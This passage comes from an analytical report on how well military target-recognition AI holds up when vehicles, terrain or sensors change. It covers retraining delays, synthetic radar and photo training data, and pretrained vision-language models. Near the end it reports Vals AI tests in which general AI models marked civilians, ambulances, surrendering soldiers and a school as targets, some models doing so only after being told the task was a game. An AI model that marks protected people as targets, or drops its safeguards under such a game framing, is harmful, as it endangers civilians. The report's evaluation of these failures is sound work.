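| Found and labelled by people | 90 | 30 |
| Of those, detected by the model | 81 | 15 |
| Missed by people | 10 | 70 |
| Of those, detected by the model | 5 | 7 |

The model finds 96 of the 120 vehicles in the archive, or 80%, but its true recall is 108 of 200, or 54%. Ukraine's 70% would be too high for the same reason if the ministry counted only targets that analysts had logged. The ministry hasn't explained how it counted.

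Using models to help with labelling can make this worse. If the model and the analyst both miss a tank under a net, the frame goes into the training set with the tank labelled as background, and training then penalises the network for detecting it. Annotators could recover some of these cases when a hidden tank drives out or opens fire, by marking where it stood in earlier video of the same spot.

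The number of hours also exaggerates how much variety there is. A drone that watches one parked vehicle for 20 minutes records 36,000 nearly identical frames. For estimating an average, m equally correlated images are worth m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0.9, the 36,000 frames are worth 1.1. (Training isn't the same as estimating an average, and a drone that circles the vehicle learns more than one that hovers, but the count of separate vehicles, places and days is still a better guide than the count of hours.)

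Kant's claim about weather and terrain can't be literally true, because Ukraine has no jungle. Small drones also often stay on the ground in high wind or freezing rain, so footage of the worst weather is probably rare. Even within Ukraine, video from one sector may not suit another. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that developers often tailor datasets to one part of the front and one type of drone. Reconnaissance drones look down from high up and far away, while attack drones fly low, so images from one may not work for the other, and the type of camera also matters.

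Ukraine's developers responded by training many small models, which CSIS reports are much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. Retraining them also takes few resources. But a model trained for one camera over one sector has a narrow range of standard conditions, so someone has to replace it when those conditions change.

### The retraining race

Suppose a new modification appears every T weeks, and it takes L weeks to collect pictures of it, label them, retrain the model and release it. The model is then out of date for L/T of the time. If T were six weeks and L four, for example, it would be out of date two-thirds of the time, and cutting L to one week would reduce that to 17%. If L is longer than T, the model is always out of date, because each new version arrives after the next modification.

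An outdated model may still be useful because not every vehicle changes at once. Suppose it finds 80% of familiar vehicles and 50% of modified ones, and 30% of vehicles carry the latest modification. Its recall falls to 71% until the update arrives and averages 74% over the six weeks. If every vehicle carried the modification, the average would be 60%.

Collecting images is slowest when a modification is new, because few vehicles have it yet. If developers need 200 separate sightings, they wait 20 days when drones film ten a day, but more than six months when drones film one a day. The number needed is uncertain. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL in June 2026 that a classifier would need thousands of images to cope with the zebra stripes that had just appeared on Russian trucks, and that the paint could then change again. A truck with a different,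 swirling pattern had already been photographed. But Stein and colleagues retrained an image editor with 14 photographs and recovered part of the lost performance, so thousands may not always be necessary.

The clearest figure for how long an update takes comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, according to CSIS. Its engineers then update every station remotely. This is an easy case because the stations stay in place and a drone can't fly past them silently.

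No comparable figure is public for cameras. CSIS says only that engineers retrain often, and UNITED24 Media says that new data arrives daily. After a new model is released, drones already in storage keep the old one until somebody updates them. Fitting the ZIR recognition kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, although most of that is hardware work. Foreign companies also have to wait for Ukraine's security delay, whose length is not public. If Ukraine needed four weeks and the delay added three, a British model would always be a modification behind in the six-week example.

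Major changes to tanks probably take longer than six weeks. Crews kept using cages and turtle shells for far longer than a few weeks, so frequent retraining should deal fairly well with cages, provided that drones can find the caged tanks. It is less likely to keep up with changes that a crew can make in an afternoon, such as new paint.

### From the steppe to the sea or the jungle

Ukraine's labelling rules and secure training system would be useful anywhere. Its pictures of Russian vehicles would help any army facing those vehicles, at least in recognising their shape, but the backgrounds are less likely to transfer. Maven reportedly did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes. Neither case involved Ukrainian data, and there has been no public test of a Ukrainian-trained model in another theatre. Developers could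 get a first estimate by training on one sector of the front and testing on another, though two sectors of the same front are far more like each other than like a jungle.

The problem is more basic at sea because the ministry's list of targets in Avengers Labs includes no ships. A network trained on this data would have no correct label for a patrol boat and would not have learned to handle waves or sun glint. Images of aerial targets should transfer better, since a Shahed over water still has mostly sky behind it when the camera points up.

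An army at the start of another war would also lack the steady supply of new footage that Ukraine's small models depend on. It could begin with Ukrainian data, but its first weeks of fighting would produce few labelled images, just when the differences from the Ukrainian data were greatest. Civilian data might fill part of the gap. CSIS finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers can draw on larger and more varied datasets than closed military programmes can, and that they retrain their models continuously.

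Britain may provide an early test of how well frontline data works elsewhere. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from its partnership with Avengers Labs will protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". One of the companies involved makes fibre-optic sensors, so the system may not rely on images alone. If it does use a recognition model trained on frontline data, nearly everyone in view will be a civilian, and that data will be of little use for distinguishing protesters from passers-by.

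## Can synthetic images replace real ones?

When developers can't photograph a vehicle, a jungle or a snowstorm, they can use software to make pictures of it. So far these synthetic images have worked better alongside real ones than in place of them. On MSTAR's radar images, the best networks trained only on simulated images reach about 88% accuracy. The gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones is much wider for photographs. In one experiment, a detector trained only on computer-rendered vehicles had a mean average precision (mAP) of 26.6, compared with 62.9 when trained on eight real photographs of each type and 77.8 when trained on both.

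### How developers make the images

Rendering starts from a 3D model, a mesh of small flat faces with colours and textures. The developer puts the model in a scene and chooses a camera position and light source, and a program calculates the colour of every pixel. The program also outputs the vehicle's bounding box and class, so nobody has to label the picture. Rendered surfaces tend to be too clean and uniform. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research in which fine detail varied less across synthetic images than across real ones, probably because the synthetic textures were more limited. A thermal image also needs a temperature for every surface. If the developer gives each part one fixed temperature, the training set will never include a tank cooling after rain.

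Radar images are harder to simulate, because solving the exact equations for the waves takes too long when a network needs thousands of images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes Salsa, a faster French simulator that treats the radar pulse as rays. Salsa sends rays at a 3D model of a vehicle, follows them as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and calculates the echo from the last surface each ray hits. It then blurs the image and adds noise to match a particular radar. To save time, Salsa calculates all the echoes from a single point on the flight path, so it leaves out how shadows shift as the aircraft moves. It also leaves out diffraction, the bending of waves around edges.

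The simulated ground and vehicles are also too uniform. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* introduces an American collection of paired real and simulated radar chips. It lists what the simulated chips lack, including rocks, plants, slopes, changes of soil, dents, dirt and the small differences between vehicles from the same factory. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the uniform ground in SAMPLE's simulated images makes their speckle and clutter brightness noticeably different from those in real images.

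Another method is to paste a vehicle into a real picture. The background has real texture and sensor noise, but the vehicle may be sharper than its surroundings, lit from the wrong side or missing a shadow. Newer software reduces these errors with "inpainting", in which an image generator draws a vehicle into a marked area and blends it with the scene. Snel (2025) applied this to drone images and recommended more varied surroundings and automatic quality checks.

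Most current image generators are diffusion models. As Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, explains, developers add random noise to real images step by step and train a network to remove it. In the usual formulation,

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from 1 for the clean image to 0 for pure noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description.

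Diffusion models produce realistic light and scenery but often get the vehicle wrong. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues note in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) that a general model can draw a generic four-wheeled reconnaissance vehicle but lacks the details of particular types. Even after extra training, their generator tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, whatever viewpoint the prompt specified. Diffusion models also reproduce the noise of their training photographs, which may not resemble that of a cheap drone camera, and the heat patterns in their synthetic infrared images are guesses.

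### When the network learns the generator

These errors are artefacts of the generator, and a network can use them as shortcuts if they differ between classes. Such differences could arise when developers have a detailed 3D model of one vehicle but only a crude model of another, a problem that Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) studied. A detector trained on both could learn to tell the vehicles apart by the amount of detail, a cue that disappears in real photographs.

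A more serious problem can arise when an army has real pictures of its own vehicles but only synthetic ones of the enemy's. The look of a real photograph then becomes a shortcut, as the viewing angle did in Shaya's experiment with missing vehicle types. Every real photograph in the training set shows a friendly vehicle, so a network that fitted the set perfectly would never label a vehicle in a real photograph as an enemy. Adding synthetic pictures of friendly vehicles would not fully solve the problem, because looking real would still rule out the enemy types. Developers would need at least a few real pictures of each type, or a way to make real and synthetic images look alike.

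Software that makes simulated radar images look more real has helped in some tests. In 2022 Camus and colleagues reviewed work in which networks trained on these refined images reached almost 95% accuracy. But the refining software must be trained on real images, and it failed on vehicle types missing from them, so it is least useful for an enemy's new vehicle.

### How a near-perfect match flattered the radar results

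SAMPLE, a dataset the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, contains about 1,300 pairs of real and simulated radar images of ten vehicle types. Its makers used photographs of the vehicles in the real images to match the doors, hatches and equipment on each 3D model, down to parts about three centimetres across. A standard network trained on the simulated images still did far worse on real images than one trained on real images.

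In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) seemed to have nearly closed the gap between synthetic and real images. They trained only on SAMPLE's simulated chips, used techniques such as adding random noise and averaging several networks, and reached over 95% accuracy on the real chips.

The following year Camus and colleagues showed how much this success depended on the close match. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real chip so that its vehicle lined up with the one in the simulated chip. Doing this in the field would require knowing which vehicle the chip showed, which is what the software is supposed to find out. Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added real chips of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The best average accuracy for single networks fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% when they also shifted the training chips at random. An army would face a larger mismatch than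 this, because the 3D models still matched the real vehicles for three-quarters of the training images.

They also simulated MSTAR's ten vehicles with 3D models from the internet. The D7 bulldozer model was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade raised, and the ZIL truck model had no rear bumper or front winch. The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% on real MSTAR chips, barely more than the 18% a program would get by always answering "BMP-2". Training had gone smoothly every time, so a developer without real test images would have had no warning of the failure.

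Camus and colleagues then developed a better training method. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above.

| Training on simulated chips | Accuracy on real MSTAR chips |
| --- | --- |
| Standard network | 23.5% |
| Random shifts of the vehicle's position | 43.1% |
| Random clutter, noise and resolution, with some bright points deleted | 50.5% |
| Small changes to each chip, chosen to make it harder for the network | 66.7% |
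| A deeper network | 73.4% |
| Averaging over ten networks and over shifted copies of each test chip | 75.3% |

Better simulation has raised the score further. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) put the same 3D models into two simulators. MOCEM, the older one, searches a model for shapes known to reflect strongly, such as plates and corners, while Salsa traces rays. Networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6% and those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4%, so the choice of simulator alone changed accuracy by almost six points. Networks trained on both scored 87.9%. About a third of these networks' errors were confusions between the two tanks, the T-62 and the T-72. They labelled 20% of the T-72 chips as T-62s, and their accuracy would have been 92.1% if the two tanks had counted as one class.

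Networks trained on real MSTAR chips score about 99%, 11 points higher than those trained on simulated images, but this difference is a poor measure of the synthetic-to-real gap. The real training chips show the same vehicles on the same grass as the test chips. Simulated training sets do not have this flaw because the developer can put every vehicle on random ground. However, the simulations copied MSTAR's radar characteristics and used nearly the same depression angle as the test, so an unfamiliar radar or a steeper view would probably lower the score. Camus and colleagues report similar results on a second set of real radar images that they had not seen while preparing the training data. This is reassuring, although they give no figures.

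### Varied or realistic?

The random clutter in the table is an example of domain randomisation. Developers vary everything that shouldn't affect the label, such as light, background, noise and position, often far beyond what is realistic. A factor that varies at random within every class can't help predict the class, so the network learns to ignore it. If the range is wide enough, the network treats a real image as one more variation.

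The 2022 experiment shows why randomisation can work better than aiming for realism. Without randomisation, the developer has to choose one brightness for the clutter. A value close to MSTAR's real average gave 43.1%, and a value that was too dark gave only 25.5%. Randomising gave 50.5%, which beat even the good guess, and an army preparing for an unknown battlefield can't count on guessing well. This step also randomised the noise, the resolution and the bright points, so the clutter may not account for the whole gain. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies of camera images in which adding variation helped more than adding realism.

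Experiments with Salsa in 2026 show that realism still matters in some respects. Camus and colleagues reduced the simulation's detail from one ray per square millimetre of surface to one per square centimetre without losing accuracy. Accuracy was 85% at these finer settings and 79.5% at one ray per 100 square centimetres. Leaving out the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground lowered accuracy more, to 77.9%. With these echoes included, accuracy was 79.4% on perfectly flat ground and between 82.3% and 86.4% on nine kinds of rough ground.

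These echoes produce some of the brightest points in a real radar image, and random noise can't replace them. A developer therefore needs to get the physics roughly right and randomise what nobody can know in advance. Networks trained on a random mix of the nine grounds averaged 86.5%, as good as those trained on the best single ground, and the developer didn't have to know which ground that was.

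### What a few real photographs add

For camera images, *Driving in the Matrix* (2016) found that a car detector learned less from one simulated street picture than from one real one, because light, colour and texture varied less in the simulated pictures. But simulated pictures are easy to produce in large numbers, and a detector trained on enough of them did better than one trained on a collection of real street photographs.

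Identifying the type of a military vehicle has proved harder. In *The effect of simulation variety*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) placed 3D models of military vehicles in front of varied backgrounds and tested which kinds of variation, such as texture, distance and rotation, helped a detector. In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) measured how much real photographs added. Training on simulated images alone gave a mean average precision (mAP) of 33.8, and adding two real photographs per vehicle type raised it to 55.9. More variation in the simulated images still helped when the training set included more real photographs.

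Fokkinga and colleagues compared rendered images with generated ones. They collected photographs of 15 types of military vehicle from the web and used eight or 24 of each type for training. They used the same photographs to adapt the diffusion model FLUX to each type by training a small set of extra weights. An AI language model wrote descriptions of new scenes, and FLUX used them to produce 150 images per type. For some images, they also gave FLUX an outline of the vehicle, drawn from a 3D model, to fix its shape and viewpoint. The table gives the mAP on 449 other real photographs, scored with a lenient rule for box placement.

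| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, rendered and generated from outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Rendered images alone gave only 26.6, less than generated images alone, but the comparison was uneven because each generator had learned from eight or 24 real photographs of its vehicle and the renderer had used none. When the detector was also trained on those photographs, rendered images improved it more than generated ones did, probably because they showed the vehicles from more sides. A generator trained only on photographs of a howitzer's front can put the howitzer in a forest or a dust storm, but may get the back wrong.

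Each real photograph improved the detector far more than each rendered image did. Adding 2,250 rendered images to eight real photographs per type raised the detector's score by 15 points, while adding 240 real photographs instead, for a total of 24 per type, raised it by 20. Once the detector had 24 real photographs per type, the rendered images added only five points.

Fokkinga and colleagues also used ten more real photographs of each vehicle type, not counted in the column headings, to choose the best version of each detector during training. An army with only eight pictures of an enemy vehicle would have to make that choice with fewer pictures or none.

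The test photographs were mostly close-ups, which suits a generator that tends to produce frontal close-ups. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that this is why outlines, which produced more varied viewpoints, helped much less with 24 photographs than with eight. That variety might be more valuable on video from a drone overhead.

### Why so few help so much

Hofmeijer and colleagues offer two explanations but regard the question as open. The first is that real images correct a detector's reliance on shortcuts. If a rendered T-90 always has an unnaturally smooth turret, a detector may learn to identify the tank by that smoothness. Even a few photographs of T-90s with rough, dirty turrets will make that cue unreliable.

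The other explanation is that synthetic images may be enough to train the network's early layers, leaving only the later ones to be adjusted with real images. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into wheels, turrets and vehicles. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differed mainly in their later layers. A few real images may therefore be enough to adjust how the later layers combine the features, whereas relearning the early layers would take far more data.

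A third possibility is that some of what the detector learned from the eight real photographs was the style of the test set. Fokkinga and colleagues took their real training and test photographs from the same web search, so the two sets probably share typical distances, viewpoints and backgrounds. If the detector did learn that style, eight peacetime photographs would help less with combat video. Researchers could check this by taking the few real training images from one source and the test images from another, for example parade photographs for training and drone footage for testing.

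### Changes that nobody simulated

A simulator varies only what its developers thought to vary. In 2021, a developer could have rendered a million T-72s in every kind of weather without including one inside a metal shed. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that some real variation may be impossible to predict, so the gap may never close completely. Even known variations take time to add. The Salsa images use one 3D model per vehicle type, and Camus and colleagues list turned turrets, removable fuel tanks and nearby trees as future work.

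A large set of real images may not represent the next mission either, because the appearance of targets changes with technology and military doctrine (Heslinga, 2024). A simulator can at least produce new images quickly. Salsa made 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, and training a network on them took a few hours. Once someone has photographed a new modification, building a 3D model of it would cause most of the delay.

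Simulation may not need to predict each modification if it teaches the network not to depend on any one part of the vehicle. For this reason, Camus and colleagues (2022) randomly deleted half of the brightest points from their simulated vehicles. Their networks, trained on images simulated from one imperfect 3D model of each type, recognised MSTAR's three real T-72s 77% of the time and its three real BMP-2s 80% of the time. The networks described earlier, trained on real chips of one T-72 or one BMP-2, recognised the other two T-72s only 72% of the time and the other two BMP-2s only 68% of the time.

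This suggests, but doesn't prove, that varied synthetic training makes a network more tolerant. The networks trained on real images used an older design and none of the randomisation, and nobody measured the effect of the deleted points separately. TNO's black bars, which hid parts of vehicles in photographs, are clearer evidence, and they recovered about six of the 30 points lost to camouflage.

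Tolerance to missing parts also helps less when a modification adds something misleading. Suppose a metal shell hides all but two of a tank's cues, and each of those two favours "tank" over "truck" by 3 to 1. Together they still favour "tank" by 9 to 1, and a network trained on incomplete tanks may recognise it. But if the shell's box shape favours "truck" by 20 to 1, the network will classify the tank as a truck. A developer could make the box shape weaker evidence of a truck by attaching random plates, bars and boxes to the simulated vehicles, without trying to predict a real design. The radar and camera studies described here did not test this.

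A network that can recognize vehicles without relying on details may also be worse at telling similar vehicles apart. Between the 2022 and 2025 experiments, overall accuracy on MSTAR rose from 75% to 88%, but accuracy on the T-72 stayed at about 77%. Errors in the 3D models could also explain the T-72 result, since the T-62 model used in 2022 had the wrong turret shape.

### Synthetic images as tests

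Developers can also use synthetic images to find out when a detector fails, because they can change one condition in a simulator and keep the rest fixed. Several conditions usually change at once in a field trial, as in the Air Force missile test.

Camus and colleagues simulated the same 3,203 views of vehicles on nine kinds of ground. Networks trained on a single kind lost 3.7 points on average when the ground changed, while those trained on all nine scored between 91.7% and 94.9% on every kind. Running this experiment with real images would have required moving ten vehicles between nine fields and flying over each field.

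Simulated tests shouldn't be used to predict accuracy in the field. The networks trained on all nine grounds averaged 93.6% on the simulated chips and about 87% on real ones, even though the researchers had distorted the simulated chips to imitate the gap between simulated and real images. Comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the scores themselves. Hofmeijer and colleagues summarise Fokkinga's (2024) results for cars as suggesting that simulations can reproduce many of the trends in real tests. Whether this also holds for tanks under nets or in smoke depends on how well the simulator handles nets and smoke.

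Developers can use image editors to test a detector on altered versions of real photographs. A developer can take 200 pictures in which the detector names the vehicle correctly, have an editor add snow, and count how many answers change. People should also try to name the vehicles in the edited pictures. If they can name one that the detector now gets wrong, the detector may be brittle, but if they can't, the snow has probably hidden too much. The developer also needs a control, such as running the detector on copies that the editor has redrawn without adding anything, because the detector may be reacting to traces of the editor instead of the snow.

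## Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general collection of images before giving it any military images. A network that has learned from millions of varied pictures should depend less on the quirks of a small military dataset, such as the grass under one T-72. If the pictures came with text, a soldier might also describe a new target in words, without waiting for photographs of it. Public tests support these hopes only in part. In one, a general model with no special training on military vehicles named them correctly about 70% of the time at 1 and 2 kilometres, but only about 35% at 3 to 5 kilometres. In another, a model pretrained on radar images misnamed five out of six vehicles in new scenes.

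Many of the losses described so far occurred in pretrained networks. TNO's detector, which lost 30 points on camouflaged vehicles, and Shaya's ConvNeXt had both been pretrained on large collections of ordinary pictures. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch on MSTAR. It scored 80.6% with the full chip and 61.8% with the central 96 by 96 pixels removed, while ConvNeXt scored 99.1% and 73.3%. The pretrained network was more accurate both when the vehicle was visible and when only the surrounding grass remained, although some of the difference is probably due to its larger size.

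### A model pretrained on radar

Radar images differ from photographs, so a model pretrained on radar images might do better. The developers of SARATR-X hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and trained the network to fill them in from the rest. This method, called masked image modelling, needs no labels, which makes large collections practical to use. Shaya then trained SARATR-X on labelled chips and repeated the background tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

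| | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, full chip | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MSTAR, vehicle removed | 79.2 | 73.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed, full chip | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed, vehicle removed | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, full chip | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, vehicle only | 26.1 | 30.8 |

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt scored almost the same on full chips, but SARATR-X scored four to six points higher when the vehicle was removed. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that pretraining a network to fill in hidden patches of radar images makes it good at modelling the texture of the ground. This is plausible because a typical vehicle's bounding box covers only about 12% of the pixels in an ATRNet-STAR chip. If the pretraining images were similar, most of the hidden patches showed ground.

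As with ConvNeXt, the scores on images with the vehicle removed don't show how much SARATR-X uses the ground when a vehicle is in view. The new scenes provide better evidence of this. Hiding the background in those scenes raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, so the background hurt SARATR-X's accuracy only slightly more, if at all.

SARATR-X's six-point deficit to ConvNeXt on full chips in new scenes is less certain. The official benchmark reverses the order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% accuracy and ConvNeXt at 16.5%, so the ranking seems to depend on the training procedure. Shaya tried one procedure and had to enlarge the chips to fit SARATR-X. In both comparisons, though, each network misidentified more than three-quarters of the vehicles in new scenes.

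### Naming vehicles with a vision-language model

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, an early and widely used one, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a piece of text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify an image, a program compares its vector v with the vector t of each candidate description:

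p(k) = exp(s cos(v, t_k)) / Σ_j exp(s cos(v, t_j))

Here cos measures how closely two vectors align, and s is a scale factor of about 100. If an image's similarity is 0.27 to "a photo of a tank" and 0.24 to "a photo of a truck", the odds for "tank" are e³, or about 20 to 1. Adding a class takes only another line of text.

Hofmeijer and colleagues explain that vectors learned this way depend less on the look of one collection, which can make detectors more robust. Some of the methods they review also use text to imitate missing conditions. A developer can use written prompts to estimate how night or bad weather would change an image's vector, apply that change to the vectors of images taken in clear daylight, and train on the result.

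This works best for things that are common in captioned pictures. *Visual prompt tuning and ensemble undersampling for one-shot vehicle classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) gives military vehicles as an example of objects on which CLIP does badly because its training data contained little like them.

Larger models do much better. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them without extra training. YOLO-World, a detector that accepts text prompts, first searched each image for anything matching "vehicle". The model being tested then received only the cropped box and had to name what was in it. One set of images came from the US Army collection described earlier and showed eight types of vehicle. The table gives the percentage of vehicles named correctly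 when the models were given a list to choose from and had to describe the vehicle before answering.

| | 1 km | 2 km | 3–5 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 73.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 46.7 | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 18.4 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o's score barely fell between 1 and 2 kilometres. Detectors trained on this collection did very well at familiar distances but badly where the camera's view of the valley was new, whereas GPT-4o had not learned to rely on a particular valley. A large general model may therefore score lower than a specialised one at its best but lose less when the scene changes. This comparison is rough because the specialised detectors' scores also cover finding the vehicle. Beyond 3 kilometres, the vehicles are less than 20 pixels wide on average, and much of the loss there probably comes from missing image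 detail, which pretraining cannot restore.

When the models had no list of answers to choose from, Ranasinghe and colleagues counted whichever word a model used most often for each vehicle type as correct. A model that called every personnel carrier a tank could have scored full marks for that type, so those scores are too high. Tests that gave the models a list avoid this problem.

Simulated rain barely changed GPT-4o's average performance on a separate set of computer-generated desert scenes. In one rainy image, however, the best model called a tank a boat, citing a curved hull and the surrounding water. This explanation seems to describe the background shortcut, although a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

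All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. No comparable public scores exist for current models on these images.

### Thermal and radar images

Vision-language models were trained mainly on ordinary photographs, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the link these models learned between images and words may not hold well for thermal images. Ranasinghe and colleagues found a smaller advantage over YOLO-World on thermal images than on colour or greyscale ones. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) tested 19 models on pairs of visible and thermal images and found that even the strongest struggled with the thermal ones, partly because few thermal images have expert captions.

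More recent models have the same weakness. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature, did worse when the colours representing heat changed, and often fell back on stock answers. A model that treats white as hot because most of its training examples showed heat that way would misinterpret images from a camera that shows heat as black.

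Extra training can help. *Thermo-VL* (2026) adapted a model to thermal images and raised its score on the visible-and-thermal questions of *RGB-Th-Bench* from 60.8 to 69.2. Its score on the visible-only questions did not change. Shrivastava and Goel got only marginal gains from fine-tuning, so the benefit seems to depend on the method and the questions. Neither thermal benchmark measures how well a model names military vehicles.

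The size of radar images adds to the difficulty. *XLSAR-Bench* (2026) uses 405 radar scenes that average 7,153 pixels on a side, about 3,000 times the area of an MSTAR chip. Both general models and models built for this field had trouble understanding whole scenes and perceiving small targets. Shrinking such a scene to 1,000 pixels on a side to fit a model's input reduces a vehicle's length from 40 pixels to about six. Cutting the scene into tiles keeps the detail but requires running the model many times.

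Adding text to radar chips doesn't by itself make a network rely on the vehicle rather than the background. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trained a model to write a sentence about each chip, but assigned one caption to each vehicle class. Such a caption is only a longer class label, so a network can predict it from the grass around the vehicle just as well as it can predict "T-72".

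### Targets described in words

Draper, an American research laboratory, has built a recognition system whose users choose the targets just before a mission. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user can define a target with a few sentences, a few example pictures or both, without retraining the system. If this worked for modified vehicles, it could cut the time needed to adapt to them from weeks to minutes. An operator could type "tank covered by a metal shed" on the day the first turtle tank appeared.

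The system was first used to find unexploded munitions on runways. For a US Navy research competition, the team described each type of munition in words, such as the shape, colour and markings of an artillery shell. Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly* reports, without figures, that the system found most of the munitions but had some difficulty telling similar types apart. The drone flew about 8 metres above the ground, and a 70-centimetre shell at that distance looks as big as a seven-metre tank does from 80 metres. The result is therefore little evidence of how the system would perform on tanks 1 kilometre away.

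Choosing the right words to describe a target is hard. In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (Kim, Karker and colleagues, 2025), six users at Draper tried to get a detector to find fighter jets among airliners and other planes in 75 pictures. With the initial description "a jet plane", the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was only 14.9. Adding details such as a sharp nose or a glass cockpit lowered the users' average score by 0.7% to 6.7% relative to that initial score.

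Kim and colleagues had more success with a tool that lists the concepts a model associates with a description. For "a jet plane", the list included "another", "seen" and "reminds". When users removed the irrelevant concepts, mAP rose by up to 2.6 points, from 14.9 to 17.5, a relative gain of 17.4%. YOLO-World, the other detector they tried, made no correct detections, whatever the users wrote.

Kim and colleagues also point out that "tank" can mean a water tank, a propane tank or a fish tank. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that changing the keywords changed YOLO-World's confidence scores for the same image, which makes it hard to set a threshold. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) provides a way to measure this sensitivity to wording on everyday objects, using several phrases of equal meaning for each class.

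Another design describes both the image and the target in words. In *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chang and Chen, 2025), one model describes a car's visible features, a search finds similar descriptions in a database, and a language model picks the make and model. This improved recognition by nearly 20% over CLIP, and adding a new car required only a new text entry. The method might suit cages and turtle shells, which are easy to describe, but nobody seems to have tested it on them.

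### What the Vals AI test can show

In November 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, examined whether leading general models would help an autonomous weapon find targets. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a computer-generated battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The researchers placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate different kinds of drone. They gave the images to 14 models from eight developers and asked the models to draw boxes around "military targets" or "military objectives".

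*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the models it tested often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of responses. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%, but in 92% when the researchers said the task was part of a video game. These percentages include responses that marked real enemy tanks, so they are not error rates.

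Vals AI also tested models on real satellite images of Minab taken before the strike on the school there. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models marked it only when the researchers presented the task as a game, and then in 28% to 41% of trials.

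A model that marks an ambulance as a target may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and marked it anyway. Asking each model to name every object before choosing targets would help show which happened. The game results suggest a change in willingness rather than recognition, since a sentence about a game doesn't change the image. Likewise, the OpenAI models' initial zero isn't evidence that they had recognised a school, because they may have declined to mark anything.

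The Vals AI test shows that broad pretraining doesn't ensure that a model will leave out protected people when asked for targets. An ordinary detector with a class for infantry and none for surrendering soldiers can't distinguish the two. The test doesn't measure brittleness, because it did not compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones. Vals AI also states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, and most of its drone images were generated, so real video might give different results.

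### Size, speed and power

A small drone can't easily carry a large model. A model with seven billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, or 3.5 gigabytes if engineers compress each weight to half a byte. Running the model also drains the battery that keeps the drone in the air. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is about this size, scored 25 points below GPT-4o at 1 kilometre. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be narrower.

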